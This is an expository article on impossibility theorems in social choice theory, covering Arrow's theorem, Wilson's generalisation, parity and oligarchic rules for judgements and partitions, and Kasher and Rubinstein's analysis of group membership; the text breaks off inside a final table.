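# Judgement and classification aggregation: impossibility theorems beyond preference orderings

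## Arrow's theorem and the general aggregation problem

Judgement aggregation and classification aggregation belong to social choice theory, the formal study of how a group turns its members' views into a view of its own. In judgement aggregation, the members judge logically connected propositions, as when a panel of judges decides whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. In classification aggregation, they sort objects into categories, as when several botanists each assign the same plants to families. If the group takes a majority vote on each question separately, its answers may contradict one another even when each member's answers are consistent. From 1975 on, a series of theorems showed that, for many sets of connected questions, any method that decides each question separately, respects unanimous agreement and always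 gives consistent answers leaves every decision to one person.

These theorems descend from a result about rankings, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

### Arrow's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), earlier writers on voting, from the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century to Duncan Black in the twentieth, studied the properties of particular procedures. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, and then in a 1951 book, Arrow instead wrote down properties that one might want and asked which procedures have them.

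Suppose that each member of a finite group of two or more people ranks the same three or more alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A rule takes these rankings and returns a ranking for the group. It must return a ranking, never a cycle, for every combination of rankings that people might submit. Arrow also requires unanimity (if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, so does the group) and independence (the group's ranking of *a* against *b* depends only on how each person ranks *a* against *b*). *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) states the theorem for strict rankings: the rules that meet all these requirements are exactly the dictatorships, in which the group's ranking is always that of one fixed person. Arrow's original version also allows ties.

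The number three matters. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, a simple majority vote meets every requirement and nobody dictates.

Independence is the most disputed requirement, and the Borda count shows what it excludes. Under this rule, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* in that order, and two rank *b*, *a*, *c*. Then *a* beats *b* by 8 points to 7. If the last two voters change their ranking to *b*, *c*, *a*, then *b* beats *a* by 7 points to 6. The group's ranking of *a* and *b* has reversed, although no voter has changed how they rank the two.

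Arrow defended independence by arguing that society can observe preferences among available alternatives but not preferences about unavailable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie objects that in the 2000 American presidential election, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and those opinions were as observable as any others. Another defence is that rules that break independence tend to let voters gain by misrepresenting their preferences, as the two voters in the Borda example do when they pretend to like *a* less than they do.

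### Rankings as answers to three questions

A ranking of three alternatives amounts to a list of answers to three yes-or-no questions. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and ask whether the voter puts *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. The questions run in a circle, hence the name cyclic coding. There are eight possible patterns of answers, and six of them are rankings:

| Ranking, best first | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* |
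|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The other two patterns are cycles. Three yes answers place *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*, and three no answers reverse the cycle. So a pattern is a ranking exactly when its three entries are not all equal, which is how *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) describes the permitted set.

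Condorcet's paradox, which he published in 1785, takes one line of arithmetic in this coding. Voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, voter 2 ranks *b*, *c*, *a*, and voter 3 ranks *c*, *a*, *b*:

| | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row above the last is a ranking, but two of the three voters answer yes in every column, so the majority's answers form a cycle. Whichever alternative the group chooses, a majority prefers another.

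### Why only a dictator is left

Majority voting meets all of Arrow's requirements except the one that the result be a ranking. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives a short proof that every other non-dictatorial rule fails in the same way. It shows that for each such rule there is a profile of rankings on which the rule produces a cycle. The argument for three alternatives goes as follows.

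Independence means that the group's answer to each question depends only on who answers yes to it. A set of individuals is a winning coalition on a question if the group answers yes when exactly its members answer yes.

Take any coalition *S*. Let exactly the members of *S* answer yes to the first question, exactly the people outside *S* answer yes to the second, and everyone answer yes to the third. Each person answers yes to one of the first two questions and no to the other, so each person's answers form a ranking. By unanimity the group answers yes to the third question, so to avoid a cycle it must answer no to at least one of the first two. If everyone instead answers no to the third question, the group must answer yes to at least one of the first two. Hence *S* wins on the first question exactly when its complement loses on the second. The same reasoning applies to any two of the questions,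 so the complement loses on the second exactly when *S* wins on the third. Therefore the same coalitions win on all three questions, and exactly one of *S* and its complement wins.

This already rules out nearly every rule. With three voters there are 216 profiles and therefore 6²¹⁶ conceivable rules, of which D'Antoni counts eight that remain. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, and one is minority rule, under which the group adopts the minority's view unless everyone agrees. Under each of the last three, the group contradicts one particular voter unless the vote is unanimous.

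To finish the proof for any number of voters, choose a winning coalition *S* that contains no smaller winning coalition. One exists, since the set of all individuals wins by unanimity and the empty set loses. Suppose that *S* has at least two members, and divide it into two non-empty parts, *T* and *U*. Let people answer like this:

| | *a* over *b* | *b* over *c* | *c* over *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
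| Members of *T* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Members of *U* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All of these are rankings. On the first question, the members of *S* answer yes, and *S* wins. On the second, only the members of *U* answer no. *U* loses because it is smaller than *S*, so its complement wins. The same holds on the third question with *T* in place of *U*. The group therefore answers yes to all three questions, which produces a cycle. So *S* must have a single member, *d*.

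It remains to show that every coalition containing *d* wins. Suppose some winning coalition *W* does not contain *d*. Let *d* alone answer yes to the first question, exactly the members of *W* answer yes to the second, and everyone answer yes to the third. Nobody answers yes to both of the first two, so each person's answers form a ranking, but the group again answers yes to all three, which no ranking allows. Every winning coalition therefore contains *d*. Any coalition containing *d* also wins, because its complement loses, so *d* is a dictator.

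For majority rule with three voters, the table with *T* and *U* is Condorcet's profile with two voters swapped. With more than three alternatives, the argument yields a dictator for each set of three. Two such sets that have a pair of alternatives in common must have the same dictator. Any two sets of three are linked by a chain in which each set shares a pair with the next, so the same person is the dictator for all of them.

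Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthen the conclusion by proving that any independent, unanimous and non-dictatorial rule must, on some profile, return a cycle through every alternative, so none ranks first. A cycle among only three alternatives might still leave a fourth ranked above them all, which the group could choose.

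The proof needs a finite society, because in an infinite one each winning coalition may contain a smaller one, and so on without end. Bonifacio shows that with finitely many alternatives, independence and unanimity make every profile dictatorial in a society of any size. A profile is dictatorial if the group's ranking coincides with some individual's and nobody who holds a different ranking can change the outcome alone. In a finite society it follows that the same individual prevails in every profile, but in an infinite society this does not follow.

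### The general problem

The proof uses only three questions, two forbidden patterns of answers and a rule that decides each question separately. None of these depends on the answers being preferences, so one can replace the rankings with any other set of permitted answers and ask whether a dictator still emerges. Robert Wilson proposed this generalisation in 1975, and *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) sets it out in the form that follows.

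There are *m* issues, each a question answered with 1 or 0. An evaluation is a string of *m* zeros and ones, one for each issue. The feasible set *X* contains the evaluations whose answers are consistent with one another. A profile consists of one feasible evaluation for each of *n* individuals, and can be pictured as a table with a row for each person and a column for each issue. An aggregator is a function *f*: *X*ⁿ → *X* that turns every profile into one feasible evaluation for the group.

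Individual and group evaluations must both belong to *X*, so neither may contain a cycle. The definition also includes Arrow's demand for generality, since *f* must give a result for every profile of evaluations in *X*. The number of individuals is finite except where a result explicitly concerns infinite societies. Each issue is also assumed to be open, meaning that some feasible evaluation assigns it yes and another assigns it no.

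Strict rankings of *k* alternatives fit this description, with one issue for each of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Four alternatives give six issues and 64 evaluations, of which 24 are feasible. (Dokow and Holzman ask about *a* over *c* rather than *c* over *a*, so their third digit is the reverse of the one in the cyclic coding.) The feasible set is quite different when a committee must judge a claim *p*, a claim *q*, and the compound claim "*p* and *q*". Four of the eight evaluations are then logically consistent: (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1).

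### Conditions on aggregators

The theorems combine a small stock of conditions. Two of the entries below, dictatorship and oligarchy, are types of rule rather than demands.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The group's position on an issue depends only on the individuals' positions on that issue. | Voting by majority on each issue meets it; the Borda count does not. |
| Unanimity | A position that everyone holds on an issue becomes the group's position. | If all voters put *a* over *b*, so does the group. |
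| Systematicity | Independence, with the same decision rule for every issue and every negation. | Demanding two thirds for a yes breaks it, because a no then needs fewer votes. |
| Monotonicity | Added support for a position never makes the group abandon it. | Minority rule breaks it: among three voters one yes carries the issue, and a second yes defeats it. |
| Anonymity | Exchanging the individuals' evaluations among them does not change the result. | A committee whose chair has two votes breaks it. |
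| Dictatorship | The aggregator always returns one fixed individual's evaluation. | The group adopts voter 2's ranking, whatever the others submit. |
| Oligarchy | The group gives one designated answer on an issue exactly when every member of a fixed group gives it. | A committee accepts a claim exactly when Ann and Bob both accept it. |

Systematicity is stronger than independence, and the difference can matter morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a group of two, Peter and Paul, decides whether to transfer some of Peter's money to Paul. In one case Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the other Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Paul supports the transfer both times and Peter opposes it. Systematicity requires the group to decide both cases the same way, while independence alone allows it to approve the first transfer and refuse the second. For rankings,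 unanimity removes this freedom, because the first step of the proof above derived systematicity from independence and unanimity. That derivation can fail for other feasible sets, so for those it matters which of the two conditions a theorem assumes.

The committee with its compound claim is such a case. Let Ann and Bob form an oligarchy whose designated answer is yes, so that the group accepts a claim exactly when both of them do. The group then accepts "*p* and *q*" exactly when both accept *p* and both accept *q*, which is exactly when the group accepts *p* and accepts *q*. The result is therefore always feasible, and the rule is independent and unanimous without being a dictatorship. It is not systematic, because a group yes requires both of them, while either one can force a no. When the same oligarchy is applied to rankings, with Ann at (1,1,0) and Bob at (0,0,1), the group answers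 no three times, which is a cycle.

If all eight patterns on three issues are feasible, majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a feasible result. Removing two patterns, all-yes and all-no, makes dictatorship unavoidable. The compound claim removes four patterns but still allows an oligarchy, so the number of forbidden patterns does not determine whether dictatorship is unavoidable. Dokow and Holzman call a set *X* of feasible patterns an impossibility domain if every independent and unanimous aggregator on it, for a society of any finite size, is a dictatorship. The general problem is to determine which sets *X* are impossibility domains.

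## Wilson's generalisation and the aggregation of partitions, 1975 to 1986

Wilson set out to show that Arrow's theorem has little to do with preferences as such. In his 1975 paper, *On the Theory of Aggregation*, he kept Arrow's two conditions, independence and unanimity, and asked which feasible sets allow almost no rule that satisfies both. Dokow and Holzman describe his answer.

A combination of positions is minimal infeasible if nobody can hold all of them together, but dropping any one makes it possible to hold the rest. In the cyclic coding of three alternatives, the three yes answers form such a combination, since any two of them belong to some ranking but all three make a cycle. The three no answers form another, the exact opposite of the first. Wilson called a pair of opposite minimal infeasible combinations on three or more issues a "single frame". His condition that the whole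 feasible set be a "frame" is based on such pairs.

He proved that if the feasible set is a frame, every independent and unanimous aggregator is a parity rule and, under a further condition, a dictatorship.

### Parity rules

A parity rule is defined by a group *R* with an odd number of members. The collective answer on an issue is yes exactly when an odd number of them answer yes, and nobody else's answer counts. The rule is independent, since the result on each issue depends only on the answers to that issue. It is also unanimous, because if all members of *R* answer yes, the number of yes answers is odd, and if all answer no, the number is zero. The parity rule is a dictatorship when *R* has one member, and it is the minority rule that came up in the proof of Arrow's theorem when *R* has three.

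Suppose three judges consider a claim *p*, a claim *q*, and the statement "*p* if and only if *q*". The consistent evaluations are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which are exactly those with an odd number of yes answers.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* if and only if *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

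The majority accepts *p* and *q* but denies that they are equivalent, which is inconsistent. The parity rule gives a consistent result on this and every other profile. Each judge answers yes to an odd number of the three propositions, so the three judges together give an odd number of yes answers. An odd total means that an odd number of propositions received an odd number of yes answers. The group accepts exactly those propositions, so it also answers yes to an odd number of them, which makes its judgements consistent.

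Few committees would want such a rule. In the table, the group rejects *p* although two of the three judges accept it. If Judge 2 switches to rejecting *p* and submits (0,0,1), only one judge accepts *p*, but the group accepts it. Dokow and Holzman call this way of avoiding dictatorship "narrow and unattractive".

For rankings, even a parity rule fails if its group *R* has at least three members. Suppose one member of *R* submits (1,1,0), another submits (0,1,1), and the rest, an odd number of people, submit (1,0,1), which are the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox. Every column then contains an even number of yes answers from *R*, so the rule gives three no answers, which form a cycle. Only parity rules with a single member remain, so Arrow's theorem for three alternatives follows from Wilson's result about frames.

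A frame alone does not guarantee a dictator. For example, on four issues, let the feasible evaluations be those with an odd number of yes answers. Four yes answers are infeasible, but any three of them are feasible. The same holds for four no answers, so these two combinations form a single frame. Yet the same count of rows and columns as before shows that every parity rule gives a feasible result on this set.

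Wilson's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for his conclusions, as the judges' three questions show. Their minimal infeasible combinations are the four patterns with an even number of yes answers. The opposite of each has an odd number and is therefore feasible. The set contains no single frame, so Wilson's theorem does not apply, even though parity rules are the only independent and unanimous aggregators there.

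### Rubinstein and Fishburn's algebra

Ariel Rubinstein and Peter Fishburn obtained that last fact from a more general theory. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) points out that they took one feasible set at a time, whereas Wilson had considered a family of them. They also let the positions be numbers. In their *Algebraic aggregation theory* (1986), an evaluation is a list of *m* elements of a field, a number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The real numbers are a field, and so are 0 and 1 alone, if 1 + 1 counts as 0.

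Their first theorem concerns feasible sets that consist of all solutions of one linear equation,

*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₘ*x*ₘ = *b*,

with at least three issues and no coefficient *b*ⱼ equal to zero. On such a set, every independent and unanimous aggregator is additive: if one column of positions is the sum of two others, the group's position on it is the sum of the group's positions on those two. If the field is finite, or if the positions are real numbers and the aggregator is continuous or monotone on each issue, one can say more. The group's evaluation is then a weighted sum of the individual evaluations,

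*f*(*x*¹, …, *x*ⁿ) = λ₁*x*¹ + … + λₙ*x*ⁿ,

with weights that add up to 1 and are the same for every issue. Suppose, for instance, that each member of a board proposes changes to the budgets of three departments, and that the changes must sum to zero. A board that decides each department's change separately, respects unanimity and responds continuously to the proposals can only take a weighted average. It cannot give the engineer more weight on the engineering budget than on the others.

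In the field of 0 and 1, each weight is 0 or 1, and the weights add up to 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1, so a weighted average is a parity rule. The judges' evaluations above are the solutions of *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 1 in this field, so by the theorem, the only possible rules are parity rules.

By a second theorem, again for finite fields, dictatorships are the only weighted averages that always give a feasible result, unless the feasible set is affine, meaning a linear subspace or a shifted copy of one. For yes-or-no issues, the affine sets are those defined only by requirements that certain groups of issues receive an even, or an odd, number of yes answers. Parity rules with three or more members always give a feasible result on exactly these sets. The six rankings of three alternatives do not form an affine set, because the number of evaluations in such a set is always a power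 of two.

The second theorem takes for granted that the aggregator is a weighted average. To exclude all other rules as well, Rubinstein and Fishburn gave two conditions on sets of yes-or-no evaluations, each of which they took to be sufficient for dictatorship. The first, as Dokow and Holzman report it, is that the set contain at least three evaluations and that all of them differ from one fixed list of answers in exactly one place. (The fixed list need not itself be feasible.)

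The simplest case is a hiring committee filling one post from three candidates. The feasible evaluations are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), each differing from (0,0,0) in one place. A short argument using winning coalitions shows that one member of the committee is a dictator.

If everyone supports either *a* or *b*, the group rejects *c* by unanimity and must appoint exactly one of the other two. As with rankings, it follows that the same coalitions win for all three candidates and that, for any coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both.

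Suppose a winning coalition with two or more members is divided into two non-empty parts, one supporting *a* and the other *b*, while everyone outside the coalition supports *c*. The outsiders lose, and somebody must get the post, so one of the two parts wins. Repeating the division on the winning part eventually leaves a single person, *d*, who wins alone. If some larger coalition containing *d* lost, its complement would win. Then if *d* supported *a*, the rest of that coalition *b*, and the complement *c*, the group would appoint both *a* and *c*, which is impossible. So every coalition containing *d* wins, and *d* is a dictator.

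Wilson's theorem does not cover this case. The three no answers are a minimal infeasible combination, but their opposite, three yes answers, is not minimal, because two yes answers are already infeasible. Conversely, the six rankings fail Rubinstein and Fishburn's first condition, since only three evaluations can differ from a given one in exactly one of three places. Rubinstein and Fishburn's two conditions together were still enough to derive Arrow's theorem.

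However, Dokow and Holzman pointed out that the second condition's definition, which they describe as "somewhat careless", does not rule out affine feasible sets. Affine sets allow parity rules, so the claim that every set meeting the condition allows only dictatorial rules is false as stated.

### Partitions

In the same year, Fishburn and Rubinstein applied this approach to sorting items into classes. A partition divides a set of items into classes so that each item belongs to exactly one. The classes have no names, so all that matters is which items go together. The "individuals" may be people, such as botanists, or criteria. In *Aggregation of equivalence relations* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1986), each of several attributes, such as leaf shape or flower colour for plants, yields a partition of the items, and the problem is to derive one overall classification from these partitions.

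Each pair of items is an issue, with 1 for "same class" and 0 for "different classes". Three items give three issues and eight patterns, of which five are partitions:

| Partition | *a* with *b* | *b* with *c* | *a* with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* and *b* together, *c* apart | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* and *c* together, *a* apart | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* and *c* together, *b* apart | 0 | 0 | 1 |
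| All three apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three missing patterns each have exactly two yes answers. They violate transitivity, the requirement that if *a* goes with *b* and *b* goes with *c*, then *a* goes with *c*. With more items, a pattern is a partition exactly when it meets this requirement for every three items.

Majority voting can violate it. Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who is a J?"* (1997), which treats the question of how a society determines its own membership, give this profile:

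| | *a* with *b* | *b* with *c* | *a* with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individual 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Kasher and Rubinstein show that one obvious repair, adding the links that transitivity requires, breaks independence. With those links added, the group puts all three items together. Now suppose that Individual 1 still puts all three together but the other two separate them all. Nobody has changed their view of *a* and *c*, but no pair has a majority any longer, so the group separates *a* from *c*.

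Boris Mirkin had studied the problem in 1975, the year of Wilson's paper, and Bruno Leclerc took it up in 1984. The theorem that later authors usually cite appears in two works of 1986, one by Fishburn and Rubinstein and the other by Jean-Pierre Barthélemy, Leclerc and Bernard Monjardet. If there are at least three items, the independent and unanimous aggregators are exactly the oligarchies, in which the group puts two items together exactly when every member of a fixed non-empty set *M* of individuals does.

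Every oligarchy produces a partition. If all members of *M* put *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, they all put *a* with *c*, and so does the group. The difficult part of the proof is showing that no other rules meet the conditions.

### Why only oligarchies remain

Here a coalition wins on a pair if the group joins the two items when exactly its members do. Choose any three items *a*, *b* and *c*, and any three coalitions, one for each pair. These coalitions can arise from a profile of partitions as long as nobody belongs to exactly two of them. The group's own answers must also form a partition, so if two of the coalitions win on their pairs, the third must win too. The whole proof consists of three choices:

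| | *a* with *b* | *b* with *c* | *a* with *c* | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | *S* | *S* | everyone | *S* wins on both of the first two pairs or on neither |
| Second choice | *S* | *T* | members of both *S* and *T* | if *S* and *T* win, so does their intersection |
| Third choice | *S* | *S* | *T*, where *T* contains *S* | if *S* wins, so does *T* |

In the first row, unanimity makes the group put *a* with *c*. Transitivity then requires it to put *a* with *b* exactly when it puts *b* with *c*. Two pairs that share an item therefore have the same winning coalitions. Two pairs without a common item, such as *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, each share an item with the pair *b*, *c*, so all pairs have the same winning coalitions.

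That is why the second and third rows can compare coalitions on different pairs. In the second row, a person in both *S* and *T* puts all three items together, a person in only one of them joins one pair, and a person in neither keeps the items apart. If *S* and *T* both win, then by transitivity the group must put *a* with *c*, so the people in both coalitions form a winning coalition. In the third row, the coalition triple is (*S*, *S*, *T*). Members of *S* put all three items together, those in *T* but not in *S* join only *a* with *c*, and the rest join nothing. If *S* wins, the group joins the first two pairs and must therefore join the third, so the larger coalition *T* also wins.

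Let *M* be the intersection of all winning coalitions. There are only finitely many, so *M* itself wins by the second row. By the third row, every coalition that contains *M* also wins, and no other coalition does, because every winning coalition contains *M*. By unanimity, the group separates two items that everybody separates, so the empty coalition loses and *M* is not empty.

The proof of Arrow's theorem went further because, for rankings, whenever a coalition loses, its complement wins. This need not hold for partitions. If half the botanists put two plants together and half keep them apart, the group may separate the plants, and may still do so if the two halves swap views. In Wilson's terms, the pattern (1,1,0) is minimal infeasible but its opposite, (0,0,1), is a valid partition, so there is no frame.

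An oligarchy is less extreme than a dictatorship, and it can even satisfy anonymity, if *M* contains everybody. However, any single member can separate any two items. In the majority example above, a rule that gives all three individuals this power separates all three items, although two of the three would join *a* with *b* and two would join *b* with *c*. The number of classes can also grow quickly. Ten criteria that each divide a city's households into two classes can together produce 1,024 classes, which is too many to be of much use to a planner.

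Donald Brown showed in 1975 that independence also leads to oligarchies when the group's preference may be a partial order, a ranking in which two alternatives may be incomparable. Leclerc and Monjardet (2010), in *Aggregation and residuation*, derive his result and the one on partitions from a single theorem about lattices, ordered structures in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound. For two partitions, this bound is the partition that groups two items together exactly when both partitions do. With partitions and partial orders, what several feasible evaluations have in common is itself a feasible evaluation. This is not true of complete rankings, because the comparisons on which two of them agree seldom form a complete ranking.

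### The rule that puts everything together

The proof uses the two halves of unanimity at different points. The first choice of coalitions uses the requirement that the group join any two items that everybody joins. Only the last step, which shows that *M* is not empty, uses the requirement that the group separate any two items that everybody separates.

As printed, the consensus condition in Kasher and Rubinstein's version of the theorem, the third in their paper, contains only the first half. It therefore admits one more rule, with *M* empty, under which every coalition wins and the group always puts all items in one class. Kasher and Rubinstein say that this rule violates their condition, but the rule satisfies it, since a rule that joins every pair also joins the pairs that everybody joins. The theorem is correct once the missing half is restored.

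Other authors have handled the exception in different ways. Leclerc and Monjardet state that an empty *M* gives the constant rule. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, lists constant functions among the unanimous oligarchies, although no constant function respects unanimity in both directions. The paper then determines which aggregators remain without any unanimity condition. Dimitrov, Marchant and Mishra (2010), in *Separability and Aggregation of Equivalence Relations*, confirm that independence and the first half of unanimity allow only the oligarchies and the constant rule. One can therefore replace the second half with the requirement that the rule not put everything together on every profile.

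### Separability instead of independence

Dimitrov and colleagues also derive the oligarchies without assuming independence. They replace it with a condition about evidence that arrives in instalments. Suppose a city planner wants to classify households by employment, religion and other attributes, and an expert reports a partition for each attribute every month. The expert separates two households under an attribute only once the data show that they differ. The planner combines two months' reports by separating any two households that either report separates.

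The planner could combine the monthly reports and then aggregate the attributes, or aggregate each month's reports and then combine the results. Conjunctive separability requires both procedures to give the same classification. A weak form of unanimity requires the group to adopt a partition if every attribute yields it. The rules that satisfy both conditions are exactly the oligarchies with a non-empty *M*. This result holds even for two items, where there is a single issue and independence rules out nothing.

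With three or more items, conjunctive separability and independence are equivalent for any rule that joins two items whenever every attribute joins them. Without that requirement, neither implies the other. For example, a rule that puts all items together if every attribute does so, and otherwise separates them all, satisfies conjunctive separability but not independence, because whether it joins two items depends on how the attributes treat the others.

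Suppose the expert follows the opposite convention and joins two households only once the data show that they belong together. Combining two months' reports then means joining whatever either report joins, plus any links that transitivity adds. The corresponding condition is disjunctive separability. The join rules are the only rules that satisfy this condition, respect unanimity in the weak form and do not depend on the names of the items. A join rule uses a non-empty set *M* of attributes and puts two items together if some attribute in *M* joins them or a chain of such links connects them.

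Join rules have the opposite fault from oligarchies. If one attribute joins *a* with *b* and another joins *a* with *c*, a rule that counts both puts all three items together, although both attributes separate *b* from *c*. A planner may require both kinds of separability so that the result never depends on which convention the expert follows or on when the data arrive. The rule must then be both an oligarchy and a join rule, which is possible only if *M* has a single member, so one attribute alone determines the classification.

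## Deciding who belongs to a group: Kasher and Rubinstein, 1997

The partition theorem is the last result in Kasher and Rubinstein's paper. Most of the paper is about the yes-or-no question of whether each member of a society belongs to some group, the Js. Each member judges everyone, including themselves, and the society must settle on a single list of Js.

Many groups need no such procedure. Parents and their children are a family whatever anyone thinks. But "family" can also mean those who claim a common ancestor, and who belongs then depends on people's views. Sometimes an institution has to know who belongs. If the Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, somebody must first determine who is a Sikh. Israel's Law of Return lets Jews become citizens, so the state has to determine who is a Jew. The letter J in the problem comes from this case.

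With *n* members there are *n* issues, one for each person's membership, and a list of Js is an evaluation. Here the people who answer the questions are also the people the questions are about, so a rule can give special weight to what members say about themselves.

The philosopher Asa Kasher had already published a procedure in 1993, based on the idea that no view should start with an advantage. It begins with a list of the people whom everybody considers Js. It then adds anyone whom at least one person on the list considers a J, and repeats this step until nobody new joins. Suppose member 1 names all three members of a society, member 2 names 1 and 2, and member 3 names only 1. Everyone names 1, and 1 names the other two, so all three are Js. Member 3 becomes a J even though only member 1 considers them one. If each member names only themselves, the list stays empty because no one is named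 by everyone.

Kasher and Rubinstein did not find a set of conditions that singles out this procedure. The obstacle was its starting point, since the procedure could just as well begin with everybody who calls themselves a J. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022) counts both versions among the rules that later authors have studied most. It is also the source of their present names, the consensus-start-respecting rule and the liberal-start-respecting rule.

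### Five conditions for self-identification

Kasher and Rubinstein's first theorem concerns a simpler rule, under which the Js are exactly those who call themselves Js. They call it the liberal rule, and it is also known as self-identification. Every list is feasible here, including the empty list and the full one. The theorem states that self-identification is the only aggregator that meets five conditions. Two of them are familiar: unanimity, which they call consensus, and monotonicity. The other three are:

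- Symmetry: two members in the same position get the same result. They are in the same position if they hold the same views about everybody else, everybody else views them alike, both or neither call themselves Js, and both or neither call the other a J.
- Weak independence: whether someone is a J depends only on the members' views of that person and on which of the others are Js.
- The liberal principle: if anyone calls themselves a J, the list is not empty, and if anyone calls themselves a non-J, the list does not include everyone.

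Weak independence is less restrictive than the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. For example, Kasher's procedure satisfies it even though member 1's opinion of member 3 counts only if member 1 is a J. The procedure violates only one of the five conditions, the liberal principle.

Only self-identification meets all five conditions. To see why, suppose that a rule meets them but leaves Ann off the list even though she calls herself a J. By monotonicity, she stays off if everyone else stops calling her a J. Call the resulting list *M*. Now consider a second profile, in which Ann and each member of *M* name only themselves, and everyone else names nobody. Unanimity keeps everyone else off the list. Ann and the members of *M* are all in the same position, so the list contains all of them or none, and the liberal principle rules out an empty list. Ann and the members of *M* are therefore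 all on it. But in both profiles the other Js are the members of *M*, and only Ann calls Ann a J, so weak independence requires the rule to classify her the same way both times. This contradicts her being on the second list but not on *M*. Exchanging yes and no gives the same contradiction for somebody who denies being a J but ends up on the list.

Kasher and Rubinstein also claimed that all five conditions are needed, and for each condition they gave a rule meant to violate only that one. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, found that two of these examples fail. The example for unanimity, meant for societies with an odd number of members, follows everyone's self-description if an odd number of people call themselves Js, and otherwise reverses every self-description. If there are three members and none of them names anyone, the rule declares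 all three to be Js, which also violates the liberal principle. The example for monotonicity accepts only members who name only themselves. If three members all name 1 and 2, the rule accepts nobody, which violates both unanimity and the liberal principle.

Symmetry, weak independence and the liberal principle imply the other two conditions, so no better examples exist. Kasher and Rubinstein's characterisation of self-identification is correct, but their claim that it needs all five conditions is false. Because three are enough, the result is stronger than they realised.

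The three conditions imply unanimity, meaning that whenever all members submit the same list, the society adopts it. If all submit the empty list, symmetry requires the same answer for everyone, and the liberal principle excludes the full list, so the result is empty. Likewise, if all submit the full list, the result is the full list. If all submit the list that contains only Ann, the liberal principle excludes the empty and full lists, and symmetry leaves two possibilities, Ann alone or everyone except Ann. The second possibility violates weak independence, because everyone supports Ann and all the others are Js, just as when all submit the full list, yet there Ann is a J and here she is not. Sung and Dimitrov extend this argument one person at a time to the remaining lists.

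Suppose that in some profile everyone supports Ann but the result is a list *M* without her. If everyone submitted *M* with Ann added, the society would adopt that list. The other Js and the views about Ann would be the same as before, but Ann would now be a J, contrary to weak independence. The same reasoning applies to someone nobody supports. Monotonicity then need not be assumed, since self-identification is the only rule left and it is monotone.

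The theorem depends heavily on the liberal principle, even though the principle seems modest because it forbids only two extreme results. Kasher and Rubinstein find it more suitable for political groups than for professional ones. If one person with no training claims to be a surgeon and nobody else does, the list of surgeons should presumably stay empty. They present the theorem as a logical exercise, not as an argument for self-identification, just as Arrow's theorem is not an argument for dictatorship. Anyone who rejects the rule in a particular case can look for which of the theorem's conditions they reject.

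### When there must be a J and a non-J

For their second theorem, Kasher and Rubinstein assume that everyone agrees that the society contains at least one J and at least one non-J. This rules out the empty and full lists for both the members and the society, leaving 2ⁿ − 2 lists. They also replace weak independence with the strict kind that Arrow used. In a society with at least three members, the only independent and unanimous aggregators are then the dictatorships. They take this result from Rubinstein and Fishburn (1986).

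Majority voting fails on a profile of three lists, {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}:

| | Is 1 a J? | Is 2 a J? | Is 3 a J? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each member leaves somebody out, but the majority includes everyone. Self-identification no longer works either, because if members 2 and 3 exchange their lists, all three call themselves Js and the rule again produces the full list.

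The three rows are the rankings from Condorcet's paradox. With three members, the theorem is Arrow's theorem for three alternatives under another name, because both problems exclude the same two patterns, all yes and all no:

| List of Js | Pattern | Ranking in the cyclic coding |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1 1 0 | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| {1} | 1 0 0 | *a*, *c*, *b* |
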